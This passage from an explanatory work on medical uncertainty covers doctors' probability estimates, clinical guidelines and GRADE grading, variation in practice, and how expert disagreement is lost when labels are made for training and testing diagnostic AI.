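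Lusted's *The Clearing "Haze"* (1991) replied to Feinstein fourteen years later, and its title suggested that the situation had improved. The field had grown. *A citation analysis of the work of Lee B. Lusted, MD* (Krages, Yuefen and Beck, 1991) counted 331 citations of his 1968 textbook by 1989, but citations don't measure how often doctors use a method. In the same issue of the journal, *Bayesian Reasoning in Medicine* (O'Connor and Sox, 1991) still discussed the obstacles to using Bayes' theorem in daily practice, and in 2018 Djulbegovic and colleagues wrote that clinicians had not widely used the threshold model.

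Doctors may follow something like the threshold model without doing the arithmetic. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of a clot in the lung and of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, as the model predicts. A version that also included intuition and expected regret fitted their choices better than the plain formula did. But the researchers had told participants the threshold for the first case of each disease, so the study shows that doctors can respond to a threshold, not that they would have found it themselves.

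### How well doctors estimate the odds

A threshold is useless to a doctor whose estimate of the probability is far off. *Battle in the Planning Office* (Boumans, 2007) retells a famous test of such estimates. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues stopped 60 doctors and students in the corridors of Harvard teaching hospitals. They described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate, then asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. Among 1,000 people there is one true case and about 50 false alarms, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and 27 said 95%.

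David Eddy described a woman with a breast lump and a 1% chance of cancer, whose mammogram then looked malignant. That result raises her chance of cancer to about 8%, but roughly 95 of 100 doctors put it near 75%. They had confused the share of cancers that give a positive mammogram with the share of positive mammograms that turn out to be cancer.

Boumans defends the doctors. Doctors learn to order a test when they are in doubt, with the probability of disease around 40 to 60%. In that range the two shares are nearly equal, and the right answer to the Harvard question would be 93 to 95%. On this view, the doctors were using a shortcut that works in the cases they normally see. This explains well how sensible people arrive at 95%, but both questions stated the starting probability, and screening programmes test healthy people at the low probabilities where the shortcut fails.

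A larger survey makes the defence harder to sustain, because it asked doctors for their own starting estimates. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave four written cases to 553 American practitioners, most of them doctors, and compared the typical answers with ranges from published studies.

| Disease and test | After a positive result: estimate (evidence) | After a negative result: estimate (evidence) |
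|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Blocked heart arteries, stress test | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

The practitioners typically gave the woman a 5% chance of breast cancer before her mammogram, when the evidence suggested 0.2 to 0.3%. They also raised their estimate too much after a positive result. With Eddy's accuracy figures, it should have risen from 5% to about 30%, not 50%.

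These were answers on a form, and nobody checked how the same people would treat a patient. A doctor who says 50% and one who says 5% might both send the woman for a biopsy, and both would be right to. The urine culture is more worrying, since a doctor who puts the chance of infection at 80% will probably prescribe antibiotics that the patient doesn't need. Practice alone may not correct such errors. Albert cites studies in which experts' estimates were reliable when they regularly learned what had happened to their patients, but many doctors never get that feedback.

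### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians and formulas on the same tasks, such as predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend or a psychiatric patient would recover. Clinicians hardly ever did better than the formulas. People usually defend judgement by saying that experience can't be written down. *The Logic of Clinical Judgment* sets out this argument by comparing an experienced clinician to someone recognising a face, who is often right but can't say how. Meehl saw that he could test judgement without settling how it works, by counting whether the clinician or the formula was right more often.

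*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. They did clearly better in nearly half the studies, about as well in nearly half, and clearly worse in eight. The clinicians' experience made little difference, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

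We can't tell from an average over 136 studies which formula to trust in which clinic. A formula can perform worse in a new setting, as in Sutton's Scottish hospitals, where doctors beat the program for abdominal pain. But a formula that only equals an expert still has an advantage, because it is cheaper and doesn't get tired.

Meehl also gave clinicians their best counterexample. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema on most Friday nights. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because such facts are too rare to appear in its data. But clinicians tend to find such exceptions too often, and when researchers let them overrule a formula freely, the predictions usually get worse.

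### Mammograms and language models

The largest recent trial compared breast cancer screening with and without AI support, rather than AI with doctors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored the images, and usually only one radiologist read those it rated as low risk. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% less reading work with the software.

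The trial's standard is unusually good because it includes cancers found after a clear mammogram. These were 12% less common in the software group, though chance could explain the difference. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The 80.5% figure also includes both dangerous tumours and slow ones that would never have troubled the woman, since finding either kind raises it.

Language models have beaten doctors by wider margins, but the evidence is more limited. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or model asks questions and orders tests. Microsoft's system reached the published diagnosis in about 80% of cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20% on a sample of them. Another language model marked the answers. The doctors could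 not look anything up or consult a colleague, as most would with such strange cases. Every patient had something remarkable, so the exercises could not show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with an ordinary headache.

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google, 2025) tested something closer to a consultation. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios typed messages to either a model or one of 20 primary-care doctors. Specialists rated the model higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. Typing suits a model better than a doctor, who normally sees patients in person, and neither could carry out a physical examination.

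In *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared a model with two experienced doctors, using the records of just under 80 real patients who had come to a Boston emergency department. From the notes made on arrival, the model gave the right diagnosis, or something very close, in about two thirds of cases, and the doctors did so in about half. Two other doctors marked the answers without knowing which came from the model. But the model depended on notes written by a nurse who had already looked at the patient and decided what was worth recording.

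Developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones, so the gap in diagnosis has probably widened. When the facts are already recorded and a later test or a specialist can establish the right answer, the case for calculation is now very strong, and a doctor who overrules it ought to be able to point to a decisive fact that the model didn't take into account. There is much less evidence about whether a doctor or a model would have noticed the right facts in the first place, or whether patients end up healthier. The choice between a threshold of 10% and one of 20% has hardly been tested. Google's specialists did rate how well the model and the doctors handled their patients' concerns, but the patients were actors, who didn't face the risk of losing their sight or the prospect of a year on steroids.

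## How guidelines turned differences between doctors into errors

Two doctors with different treatment thresholds will treat similar patients differently. One such disagreement may go unnoticed, but thousands of them show up when somebody counts operations town by town. Researchers in Vermont began doing these counts around 1970, and doctors, insurers and governments have argued ever since about which differences are mistakes.

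### Tonsils in Vermont

John Wennberg, a doctor trained in epidemiology, directed a federal programme to spread new treatments across northern New England. He and Alan Gittelsohn divided Vermont into 13 areas by the hospital residents mostly used. The state was small, rural and fairly uniform. Bronner and Goodman (2022) recall in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* that the researchers expected to find widespread shortages of care. Instead, they found that admissions, operations and spending per person differed widely between areas whose residents seemed to need much the same care.

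Tonsil removal became the best-known example of differences between doctors. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 70% of children in Stowe had had their tonsils removed by age 15, compared with 20% in nearby Waterbury. Wennberg later calculated what such differences cost in Maine. Communities where few children had the operation spent 85 cents per person on it, while those where it was common spent $4.55. Nationwide, spending at the lower rate would have totaled less than $200 million, and at the higher rate nearly $1 billion, in 1975 dollars.

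In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) took variation in care between small areas as a sign of "considerable uncertainty" about how well the services worked. Wennberg developed this into a theory of professional uncertainty, in which rates differ because doctors judge similar patients differently. By 1984 he was reporting that 85% of medical procedures varied more than threefold between regions, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *modus operandi* (1984).

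Wennberg's group talked to doctors in Maine and found two theories behind the different rates of surgery for an enlarged prostate. Some doctors operated early to prevent worse trouble later, while others operated only to relieve symptoms and otherwise preferred to wait. Both approaches were reasonable, and no trials had shown which left men better off.

David Eddy, whose mammogram question had misled many doctors, gave the fullest account of how uncertainty produces variation in a 1984 article, "Variations in Physician Practice". Columbia University's *The Clinician as Patient's Agent* lists where he found ambiguity: telling normal from abnormal, defining diseases, collecting accurate data, evaluating tests and measuring outcomes. Two careful doctors can disagree on any of these. But if each doctor guessed independently, the differences would largely average out within a town. Eddy argued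 that towns differ because a doctor who is unsure finds it safest to do what colleagues nearby do.

Doctors may also differ for reasons other than uncertainty. Bronner and Goodman describe a comparison of Boston and New Haven, which both have prestigious teaching hospitals. Boston's doctors used twice as many resources on their patients, and most of the extra hospital beds went to people whose admission was discretionary, yet death rates were virtually the same. Boston's doctors may have filled beds because they were available. But a comparison of New England, Norway and the English West Midlands found that most operations had a similar rank for variability in all three, though each paid its surgeons differently. This suggests that doubts about the operations themselves played a part.

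The choice of explanation matters because governments use it to justify what they do next, as HQSC's *Variation literature review and discussion* (2014) observes from New Zealand. A government can close hospital beds if beds create their own demand, or fund research and tell doctors the results if doctors are uncertain.

Researchers came to call much of this variation "unwarranted", which *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* defines as variation that patients' needs or preferences don't explain. The word implies that someone is making a mistake without identifying who. Stowe's surgeons may have removed too many tonsils, or Waterbury's too few, or both. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* says that studies of small areas can't show which rate is right. It also reports that tonsillectomy rates still varied 6.5-fold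 across Australia in 2015, some 80 years after a researcher named Glover first noticed such differences in English and Welsh school districts.

### Agreement, then evidence

Calling one of two doctors wrong requires a standard. One way to set a standard is to have experts meet until they agree, and the US National Institutes of Health began running consensus panels for this purpose in 1977. *Physician uncertainty and the art of persuasion* defends such panels, arguing that research and decision analysis can't deal with uncertainty on their own, and treats practice guidelines as part of the same effort. But a panel can agree and still be wrong. If all its members had learned to operate early on enlarged prostates, they would probably have recommended early surgery.

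Evidence-based medicine offered a standard that didn't depend on the individual doctor. In 1992 a group led by Gordon Guyatt at McMaster University in Canada presented it as a new way of teaching medicine that relied less on intuition and unsystematic experience and more on clinical research. Its founders defined it as combining the best available evidence with a doctor's expertise and a patient's values (Jack, Hancock and colleagues, 2026, *What aspects of clinical uncertainty are addressed by published competencies*).

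Originally each doctor was supposed to find and judge the studies. Few had time to do this between patients, so committees increasingly read the studies and published guidelines. In 1970, if a surgeon in Stowe and a surgeon in Waterbury disagreed, they simply had different opinions. Once a committee has published a recommendation, at least one of them is departing from it and may have to explain why.

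### How GRADE keeps two judgements apart

A guideline committee starts with a specific question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes in people with a certain heart condition. Reviewers search for every relevant study, assess its quality and, where they can, pool the results. A panel then weighs the benefits against the harms and writes a recommendation.

Many committees use a scheme called GRADE, in which they make two separate judgements. The *certainty of the evidence* is how confident the reviewers are that the estimated effect is close to the truth, rated as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have flawed methods, conflict with each other, involved different kinds of patients from those the guideline covers, or had too few patients, or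 if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

The *strength of the recommendation* is a judgement about what to do. A strong recommendation means nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment. A weak one means most would but many would not, so the doctor should find out what this patient prefers.

The strength of a recommendation does not always match the certainty of the evidence. If large trials showed with high certainty that, for every 100 patients, a drug prevents one stroke and causes one serious bleed, the recommendation should still be weak, because patients will differ over which they fear more. Conversely, a panel might strongly recommend prompt steroids for giant cell arteritis because patients may go blind without them, even though the evidence is of low certainty because nobody is likely to run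 a trial that withholds them.

GRADE improves on MYCIN, whose certainty factors mixed the strength of the evidence with the harm of being wrong. A reader of a GRADE table can see which kind of doubt the panel had. Committees often print the result as a code, with 1 for a strong recommendation and 2 for a weak one, followed by A, B or C for the quality of the evidence. The code's effect then depends on how hospitals, health services and courts use the recommendation.

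### 1,193 recommendations

A hospital can turn a guideline into a protocol by building it into software. *Implementation of a software-based decision support tool for guideline-appropriate preoperative evaluation* (Kagerbauer, Wißler and colleagues, 2024) tested such a program at a university hospital in Munich. Before an operation, an anaesthetist decides whether to clear the patient for surgery or order more tests. In the study, 204 patients with serious illnesses who were waiting for planned surgery each saw the anaesthetist on duty, usually a doctor still in training, and separately an anaesthetist who followed the software. An expert who had studied all the guidelines then reviewed the records and decided what should have happened.

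The anaesthetists on duty cleared 74% of the patients, the expert 48% and the software 18%. The software and the doctors on duty each agreed with the expert in about two thirds of cases. The software recommended tests that the expert thought unnecessary in 31% of patients, while the doctors on duty omitted tests that the expert thought necessary in 29%.

The codes explain much of the software's caution. For these patients, it produced 1,193 recommendations for tests from the European anaesthesia guideline.

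| Code | Recommendation | Quality of evidence | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Strong | High | 8 |
| 1B | Strong | Moderate | 13 |
| 1C | Strong | Low | 191 |
| 2A | Weak | High | 362 |
| 2B | Weak | Moderate | 378 |
| 2C | Weak | Low | 241 |

More than four fifths of the recommendations were weak, and only 21 were strong and backed by evidence of at least moderate quality. The program displayed these grades, but the study's rules required the anaesthetist to follow every recommendation, so the committee's doubts no longer affected what happened to the patient. A weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence (2C) delayed an operation just as surely as a strong one based on high-quality evidence (1A).

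The developers had already removed vague wording while writing the rules. The program accepted only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, so somebody had to decide what each loose phrase meant. Three experts also had to settle conflicts between guidelines. The German guideline recommended a heart ultrasound only for new, unexplained breathlessness or worsening heart failure, while a European one recommended it for anyone with heart failure before medium- or high-risk surgery.

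Kagerbauer and colleagues conclude that vague recommendations "cannot be translated into digital rules", and that weak or poorly evidenced ones should be non-binding information at most. The experts did, however, translate some unclear wording by choosing one meaning for it, and as with MYCIN's numbers, later users can't see that choice.

Their figures also suggest that a better program would require the strong recommendations and only list the weak ones. The duty doctors followed 81% of the 212 strong recommendations, and the expert thought only six didn't apply. Such a program would have matched the expert's judgment on nearly all the strong recommendations and reminded the doctors of tests they had missed.

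The study does not show that the reminders would have helped patients. The expert ordered heart tests for five patients because the duty doctors had broken a well-supported recommendation, and none of the tests found anything critical. Five patients in the study died in hospital. The software would not have cleared any of them at the first visit, while the expert and the duty doctors had cleared two, one of whom was having surgery to relieve symptoms near the end of life. These numbers are far too small to show that more tests would have saved anyone. The expert was also a single person who never met the patients, and another expert might have made different decisions.

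### From "offer" to a target

A health service can also measure how often doctors follow a recommendation and pay them for following it. Cupit, Rankin and colleagues traced one English example, the use of statins to prevent heart attacks and strokes, in *Overruling uncertainty about preventative medications*. They interviewed 24 patients, nine doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants, and 14 other people such as local health managers, and observed 32 hours of appointments.

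In 2014 NICE, which writes guidelines for the English health service, recommended that clinicians offer a statin to people with more than a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. "Offer" is NICE's word for a strong recommendation. Suppose a statin cuts the risk by a quarter. Of 40 people with a 10% risk, four would have a heart attack or stroke without the drug and three with it, so one person benefits, and nobody can tell which one. NICE also told clinicians to discuss the benefits and risks, and to take account of the patient's preferences, frailty and chances of improving their health in other ways.

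Software calculates the patient's risk as a percentage, so the uncertainty about the future is still visible. The 10% threshold then divides patients into those who should get the offer and those who need not. Any yes-or-no decision requires a threshold, and little is lost as long as the doctor and patient still discuss the percentage.

More is lost when managers start counting, because prescriptions are much easier to count than good conversations about whether to take a drug. Grant's *The impact of pay-for-performance on professional boundaries in UK general practice* describes how a 2004 contract made the income of general practices depend largely on measures of quality. Cupit and colleagues report that these payments rewarded practices for finding and treating people at risk, and that managers compared practices and singled out the lowest performers for improvement.

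One general practitioner called the evidence "absolutely top drawer" and described telling patients "we know this works". That is true of the 40 people as a group, but it doesn't answer a patient who asks whether a statin makes sense for them. A nurse described patients' worries as "barriers" to break down, though she also said the choice was theirs and she would stop the tablets if they had side effects. Another patient, whom the researchers call Sarah, had diabetes and had stopped her statin because she felt so unwell. When a nurse working through a computer template asked whether she was taking it, Sarah quietly said no. She didn't explain why because she expected disapproval, and the nurse showed little interest in asking.

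Cupit and colleagues blame the measures rather than the individual clinicians. The measures probably do matter, but other things also contributed. One doctor found it hard to explain to a patient what a 21% risk means, and another said that many doctors don't understand such figures themselves. Clinicians might well fall back on "this works" even without the measures. The study's evidence about conversations on statins also came mainly from interviews, so it can't show how often clinicians overrode patients' doubts.

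Other research suggests that the pressure varies considerably. *The Disparate Approaches of General Practitioners to the Pharmaceuticalisation of Cardiovascular Disease* (Douglass and Calnan, 2021) reports interviews with 20 general practitioners, whose attitudes to preventive drugs and to the guidelines differed greatly. In *Patient and general practitioner attitudes to taking medication to prevent cardiovascular disease* (2011), Gale, Greenfield and colleagues gave doctors and patients in Birmingham detailed figures on the risks and benefits. Opinions varied widely in both groups, and many people wanted to consider lifestyle changes first. One would expect this variation if a 10% threshold suits some people and not others.

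Managers have a good reason to count untreated patients, however. NHS Somerset's *Somerset ScoreCard Cardiovascular Indicator Supporting Tool* (2025) estimates that giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to another 4,719 people who already have cardiovascular disease could prevent about 283 heart attacks, strokes and similar events and save 34 lives. That is one event prevented for every 17 people treated, and some of those people may never have been offered the drugs. But the document's count of 15,385 high-risk people without a current prescription includes anyone who considered the drugs carefully and declined them. English payment rules have let practices leave out patients who decline treatment, but only if somebody records the refusal.

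### When a guideline reaches a court

A court also has to answer a yes-or-no question when it decides whether a doctor's care was acceptable. Kagerbauer and colleagues note that their guidelines are not legally binding and that departing from them has little consequence for an anaesthetist. Courts elsewhere commonly treat a guideline as evidence of good practice but not as conclusive, so an expert witness can still point out that a recommendation was weak.

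In the 1990s Maine tried giving guidelines more legal force. Doctors in several specialties could defend themselves against a malpractice claim by showing that they had followed an approved protocol, while patients could not use the protocol against a doctor who hadn't followed it. This spared doctors from ordering tests only to protect themselves. But such a rule also gives doctors a reason to follow the protocol when it doesn't suit the patient, because compliance is easier to prove than good judgement.

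### Do guidelines teach doctors to reject doubt?

Some sociologists see guidelines as part of a wider effort to control doctors' judgement. In *The Gold Standard* (2003), Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg examine how standards make medical work more uniform and easier for outsiders to hold to account. Ariane Hanemaayer's *The Impossible Clinic* (2019) is more critical and treats evidence-based medicine as a way of regulating how doctors think. If these sociologists are right, doctors who leave a question open may start to look as if they haven't read the guideline.

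Interviews give this some support. In those for *Ordinary defensive medicine* (Cordey, Chatelard and colleagues, 2024), 38 general practitioners, most of them French or Swiss, discussed whether medicine treats too much. They felt pressure from patients, the health system and society. One of their responses was to rely on evidence-based medicine, which the researchers interpret as partly a defence against the doctors' own unease. Donald Light had similarly watched psychiatric trainees adopt a school of thought so that they would know what to do.

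But Timmermans and Berg also stress that standards work only because staff adapt them to the case in front of them. Timmermans and Angell interviewed 17 trainee paediatricians for *Evidence-based medicine, clinical uncertainty, and learning to doctor* and found that research could add to doubt. They called trainees who looked up the literature "librarians" and those who judged it critically "researchers", and both groups could run into new uncertainties. A trainee who reads the journals instead of relying on an experienced consultant's one answer may find three trials that disagree, and may need to work out whether any of them included children like the one on the ward. The study found no sign that the trainees had become less humane.

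*On the challenges of using evidence based information* reports that doctors who tolerate uncertainty poorly order more tests and are less likely to follow guidelines. This is puzzling if one expects guidelines to appeal to such doctors. Perhaps following a guideline that advises against a scan would leave an anxious doctor with more doubt than they can stand.

Jack and colleagues used 44 studies to list the kinds of uncertainty doctors face, and compared the list with 30 published competencies in evidence-based medicine, the skills that students and doctors are supposed to acquire. The competencies covered scientific and technical uncertainty and ambiguous evidence well, but had much less on ethical questions, the practical limits of a health system, and patients whose accounts don't fit together. Only 11 of the 30 dealt with probability and seven with complexity. How doctors behave and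 feel when they are unsure came up almost entirely in the later steps, about applying evidence and reviewing one's own practice, and in three competencies written for everyday general practice.

One researcher did the matching, and a list of competencies shows what teachers intend rather than what doctors learn. Still, the matching suggests a narrower version of the sociologists' claim. Evidence-based medicine trains doctors to doubt a study, and does so more thoroughly than Fox's Cornell teachers could have in the 1950s. It gives them less help with a patient like Sarah, who was unsure how she wanted to live.

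### What happened to patients

The best argument for guidelines is that they often improve care. Jeremy Grimshaw and Ian Russell reviewed 59 evaluations of guidelines in 1993 and found that all but four reported significant improvements in what doctors did. Only 11 had measured what happened to patients, and nine of those reported improvement. Studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, but the published record is still better than that of most attempts to change doctors' habits.

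Standards also help people who have to work together. The Norwegian rule that a patient with suspected arteritis should reach a specialist within 24 hours lets a clinic keep a scanner and a sonographer ready, which it could hardly do if every referring doctor defined urgency differently. Anaesthetists also learned from the unflattering Munich codes that most of the tests they argue about rest on weak recommendations, which they could not have learned from a confident colleague.

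Measuring variation can help even when nobody imposes a rule. Managed Care's *9 Ways To Reduce Unwarranted Variation* describes a group that studied 15,095 heart bypass operations between 1987 and 1993. Hospitals shared their results, trained staff in quality improvement and visited one another. Deaths fell by 24%. Heart surgery was improving elsewhere too, so these efforts may not account for the whole fall. But the surgeons treated their differences as something to learn from, without needing to decide in advance who was wrong.

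There is less evidence that paying doctors to follow guidelines benefits patients. In 2016, Andrew Ryan and colleagues compared Britain with similar countries and found that the British payment scheme for general practices had no clear effect on deaths from the conditions it covered.

A standard can also spread a mistake. In the 2000s, American guidelines recommended beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for some patients at high risk of heart trouble during surgery not involving the heart. In the POISE trial (2008), 8,351 surgical patients received either a beta-blocker or a placebo. The drug prevented heart attacks, but it caused more strokes, and 3.1% of the patients who took it died, compared with 2.3% of the others. Critics blamed the high dose, which began only hours before surgery. Even so, some doctors who were slow to adopt the drug probably spared their patients harm, though auditors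 at the time would have counted their caution as a failure.

Less variation does not always mean better care. A reader responding to the *BMJ* article *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* pointed out that regions can become more alike because those with low rates catch up with those with high rates. In 2003 surgeons performed about 43 spine operations for every 10,000 older Americans on Medicare, and about 3.4 for every 10,000 people of that age in Spain's public health service. If every American region had matched the national average, an auditor who only compared those regions with each other would have found nothing to correct.

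## How disagreement between experts is removed from the data

An auditor can compare a surgeon with a published guideline, but a developer who trains a model to recognise skin cancer needs an answer for every photograph. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match these answers, and the developer then tests it on photographs not used in training. The recorded answer is the *reference label*. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the "ground truth", a term used in remote sensing since the 1960s, according to *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*. In remote sensing, it could mean a measurement made on the ground, as opposed to an interpretation of an image taken from far away, but in medicine the "ground truth" is often itself an interpretation of an image.

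Medicine's own term, "reference standard", implies less. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Mermel (2021) defines it as "the best available method" for telling whether a patient has a condition, and adds that opinion and practice determine which method that is.

### What each kind of label leaves out

| Source of the label | How it works | What it discards |
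|---|---|---|
| One reader | One doctor's answer becomes the label | Whether a second doctor would agree |
| Majority vote | The most common answer among several doctors wins | The minority's answer and the size of the majority |
| Discussion or adjudication | Doctors talk until they agree, or another doctor decides | Their first opinions, and who gave way |
| Biopsy or later outcome | A pathologist examines tissue, or researchers wait to see what happens | Patients who had no biopsy or never came back |
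| Billing code | Researchers copy the diagnosis from the hospital's claim for payment | The doctor's doubts and reasons |

Discarding an opinion is sometimes right. If nine doctors judge a mole harmless and the tenth clicks the wrong button, a majority vote corrects the mistake. Discussion can do better, because one doctor may point out a detail the others missed. But the final label looks the same whether the doctors were persuaded or a junior doctor deferred to a senior one.

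Billing codes are easy to obtain because hospitals have already assigned them, but American rules for coding an uncertain diagnosis differ between inpatients and outpatients. If an inpatient is discharged with "probable" giant cell arteritis, the hospital codes the disease as if it were established. An outpatient clinic that writes the same words must code only what it is sure of, such as the headache. A researcher who collects both records gets one case with arteritis and one without, even though the two doctors may have been equally unsure.

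### Six specialists out of ten

Suppose ten specialists look at 100 similar skin lesions, and for each lesion six of the ten say it is malignant. Majority voting labels all 100 malignant, so a model that fits the labels perfectly assigns each lesion a 100% chance of cancer. If the developer instead shows each lesion to one specialist chosen at random, about 60 are labeled malignant and 40 benign. Because the lesions look alike, the model's best prediction for each is then a 60% chance of cancer.

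The 60% describes how specialists vote, and neither figure is the frequency of cancer. If biopsies later found cancer in 30 of the 100 lesions, both figures would have been far too high. The 60% would still pass a calibration test, which checks whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, if the developer tested it on more labels of the same kind.

Majority labels also distort comparisons between models and doctors. Suppose the majority label is malignant for each of 100 lesions, but a typical specialist calls only 60 of them malignant. A model that calls every lesion malignant matches all 100 labels, while the specialist matches 60. The model appears to outperform the specialists whose opinions produced the labels, though it may be no better at recognizing cancer.

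Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate how far disagreement among the doctors who label the data limits another doctor's score. If three doctors in five give the majority answer, another doctor with similar training should match it about 60% of the time, and has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 labels out of 100. If nine in ten agree, that chance rises to 99%. They compared the prediction with 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled and three others had read. The three matched the label 95% of the time when the first five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, where random guessing would give 50%.

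Split cases can also hide a model's weaknesses. One task was to spot medical devices on the X-ray. On a scale where 1 means no missed devices and no false alarms, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous cases, and two leading general-purpose models scored more than 0.2 lower. On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72, slightly below the models. Averaging over all the cases therefore understates the gap on the unanimous ones, which is the gap that matters. Elangovan and her colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. Developers have since released stronger models, but averaging can hide their weaknesses in the same way.

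### When melanoma comes second

Dermatologists usually give a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies how these lists are turned into labels in a Google dataset of skin photographs covering 419 conditions. The usual method gives a diagnosis one point each time a dermatologist ranks it first, half a point for second place and a third of a point for third. The diagnosis with the most points becomes the label.

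In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, but they tended to rank haemangioma higher. If tied diagnoses each get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.3. A model that suggests haemangioma and two kinds of mole, but not melanoma, then gets full marks.

Stutz and his colleagues treated the six lists as limited evidence about which diagnosis was most likely. For each case, they used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the lists, then checked how often the top diagnosis was among the classifier's three suggestions. In one version of the analysis, the classifier that left out melanoma succeeded 70% of the time, while another that included both diagnoses always succeeded. The result depends on how much one trusts the dermatologists, so the team repeated the analysis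 with different levels of trust.

In at least a quarter of the cases, the top diagnosis was seriously in doubt. At a medium level of trust, a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible labels the team used, and testing against the usual single label tended to overestimate performance. Scores fell much further when a classifier had to identify the two or three most likely conditions rather than just include the top one. This stricter test also changed the ranking of the four classifiers, so a company could choose a different product depending on how it handled the disagreement.

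Two dermatologists then reviewed some of the most disputed cases. They blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or unclear photographs, and only a little on mistakes. The review was informal, but if they were right, better-trained labellers would not settle many of these cases, because someone would have to examine the patient or take a biopsy.

### A biopsy is also a reading

Biopsies give a better standard than photographs. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines images that both AI models and dermatologists tended to misread. Most of the diagnoses had been confirmed under the microscope, which shows that readers can agree about a photograph and still be wrong. But pathologists can also disagree about what they see under the microscope, as they did with the arteritis biopsies.

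In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists to review 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For early melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue, all eight agreed on only 10 of 73.

The most experienced pathologist decided the 72 cases in which the panel had no majority. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others, and gave that label to 37 of the 72 cases. A model trained on the data may learn one person's leanings in the cases that divided the panel. The review also exposed probable mistakes, since in 11 cases all eight experts agreed on a diagnosis that contradicted the hospital's original one.

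Transplant medicine relies on agreement even more openly. When doctors suspect that a patient's immune system is attacking a transplanted kidney, a pathologist examines a biopsy using the Banff classification, which experts first met to draw up in Banff, Canada, in 1991. The pathologist grades features such as inflammation, and rules combine the grades into a category. If inflammation affects up to a quarter of the unscarred outer kidney, the result is usually "borderline" at most. If it affects more than a quarter and there is also enough inflammation inside the kidney's tubules, the result counts as rejection.

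The experts agreed on 25% because they needed a cutoff, and nothing special happens in the kidney at that level. They sometimes change their cutoffs. In 2019 they raised the minimum inflammation for a borderline result, so some biopsies would have lost that label without any change in the tissue.

The transplant specialist Naesens (2023), in *Embracing the Wisdom of Ancient Greece in the Era of Personalized Medicine*, calls classifications like Banff "inherently imperfect" because doctors can't establish the final truth. He still wants a worldwide consensus because without one, patient care would vary even more between hospitals and countries. Shared categories also let researchers compare rejection rates. A developer who trains a model on these categories can show that it applies the Banff rules as experts do, but this doesn't show that it can predict which kidneys will fail.

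### Five tools in one hospital

Hospital managers who buy such tools may see the accuracy score long before they think about the labels. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is based on 11 months of observation in the radiology department of a large American hospital as it evaluated five AI tools. Developers had reported scores between 0.79 and 0.99, where 1 means a perfect match with the labels. The managers, mostly practising radiologists, at first mainly asked who had made the labels, and trusted labels made by experienced specialists.

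They then tested the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five disappointed them. One tool was supposed to outline brain tumours, but its outline included half the scalp.

The managers looked for explanations in how people had produced the labels. They found that radiologists reading mammograms for one developer's study had not seen the patients' earlier images. The developer wanted a fair comparison with software that used only the current image, but a radiologist who ignored earlier images in normal practice would be committing malpractice. The labels contained the experts' conclusions but omitted much of how experts normally reach them.

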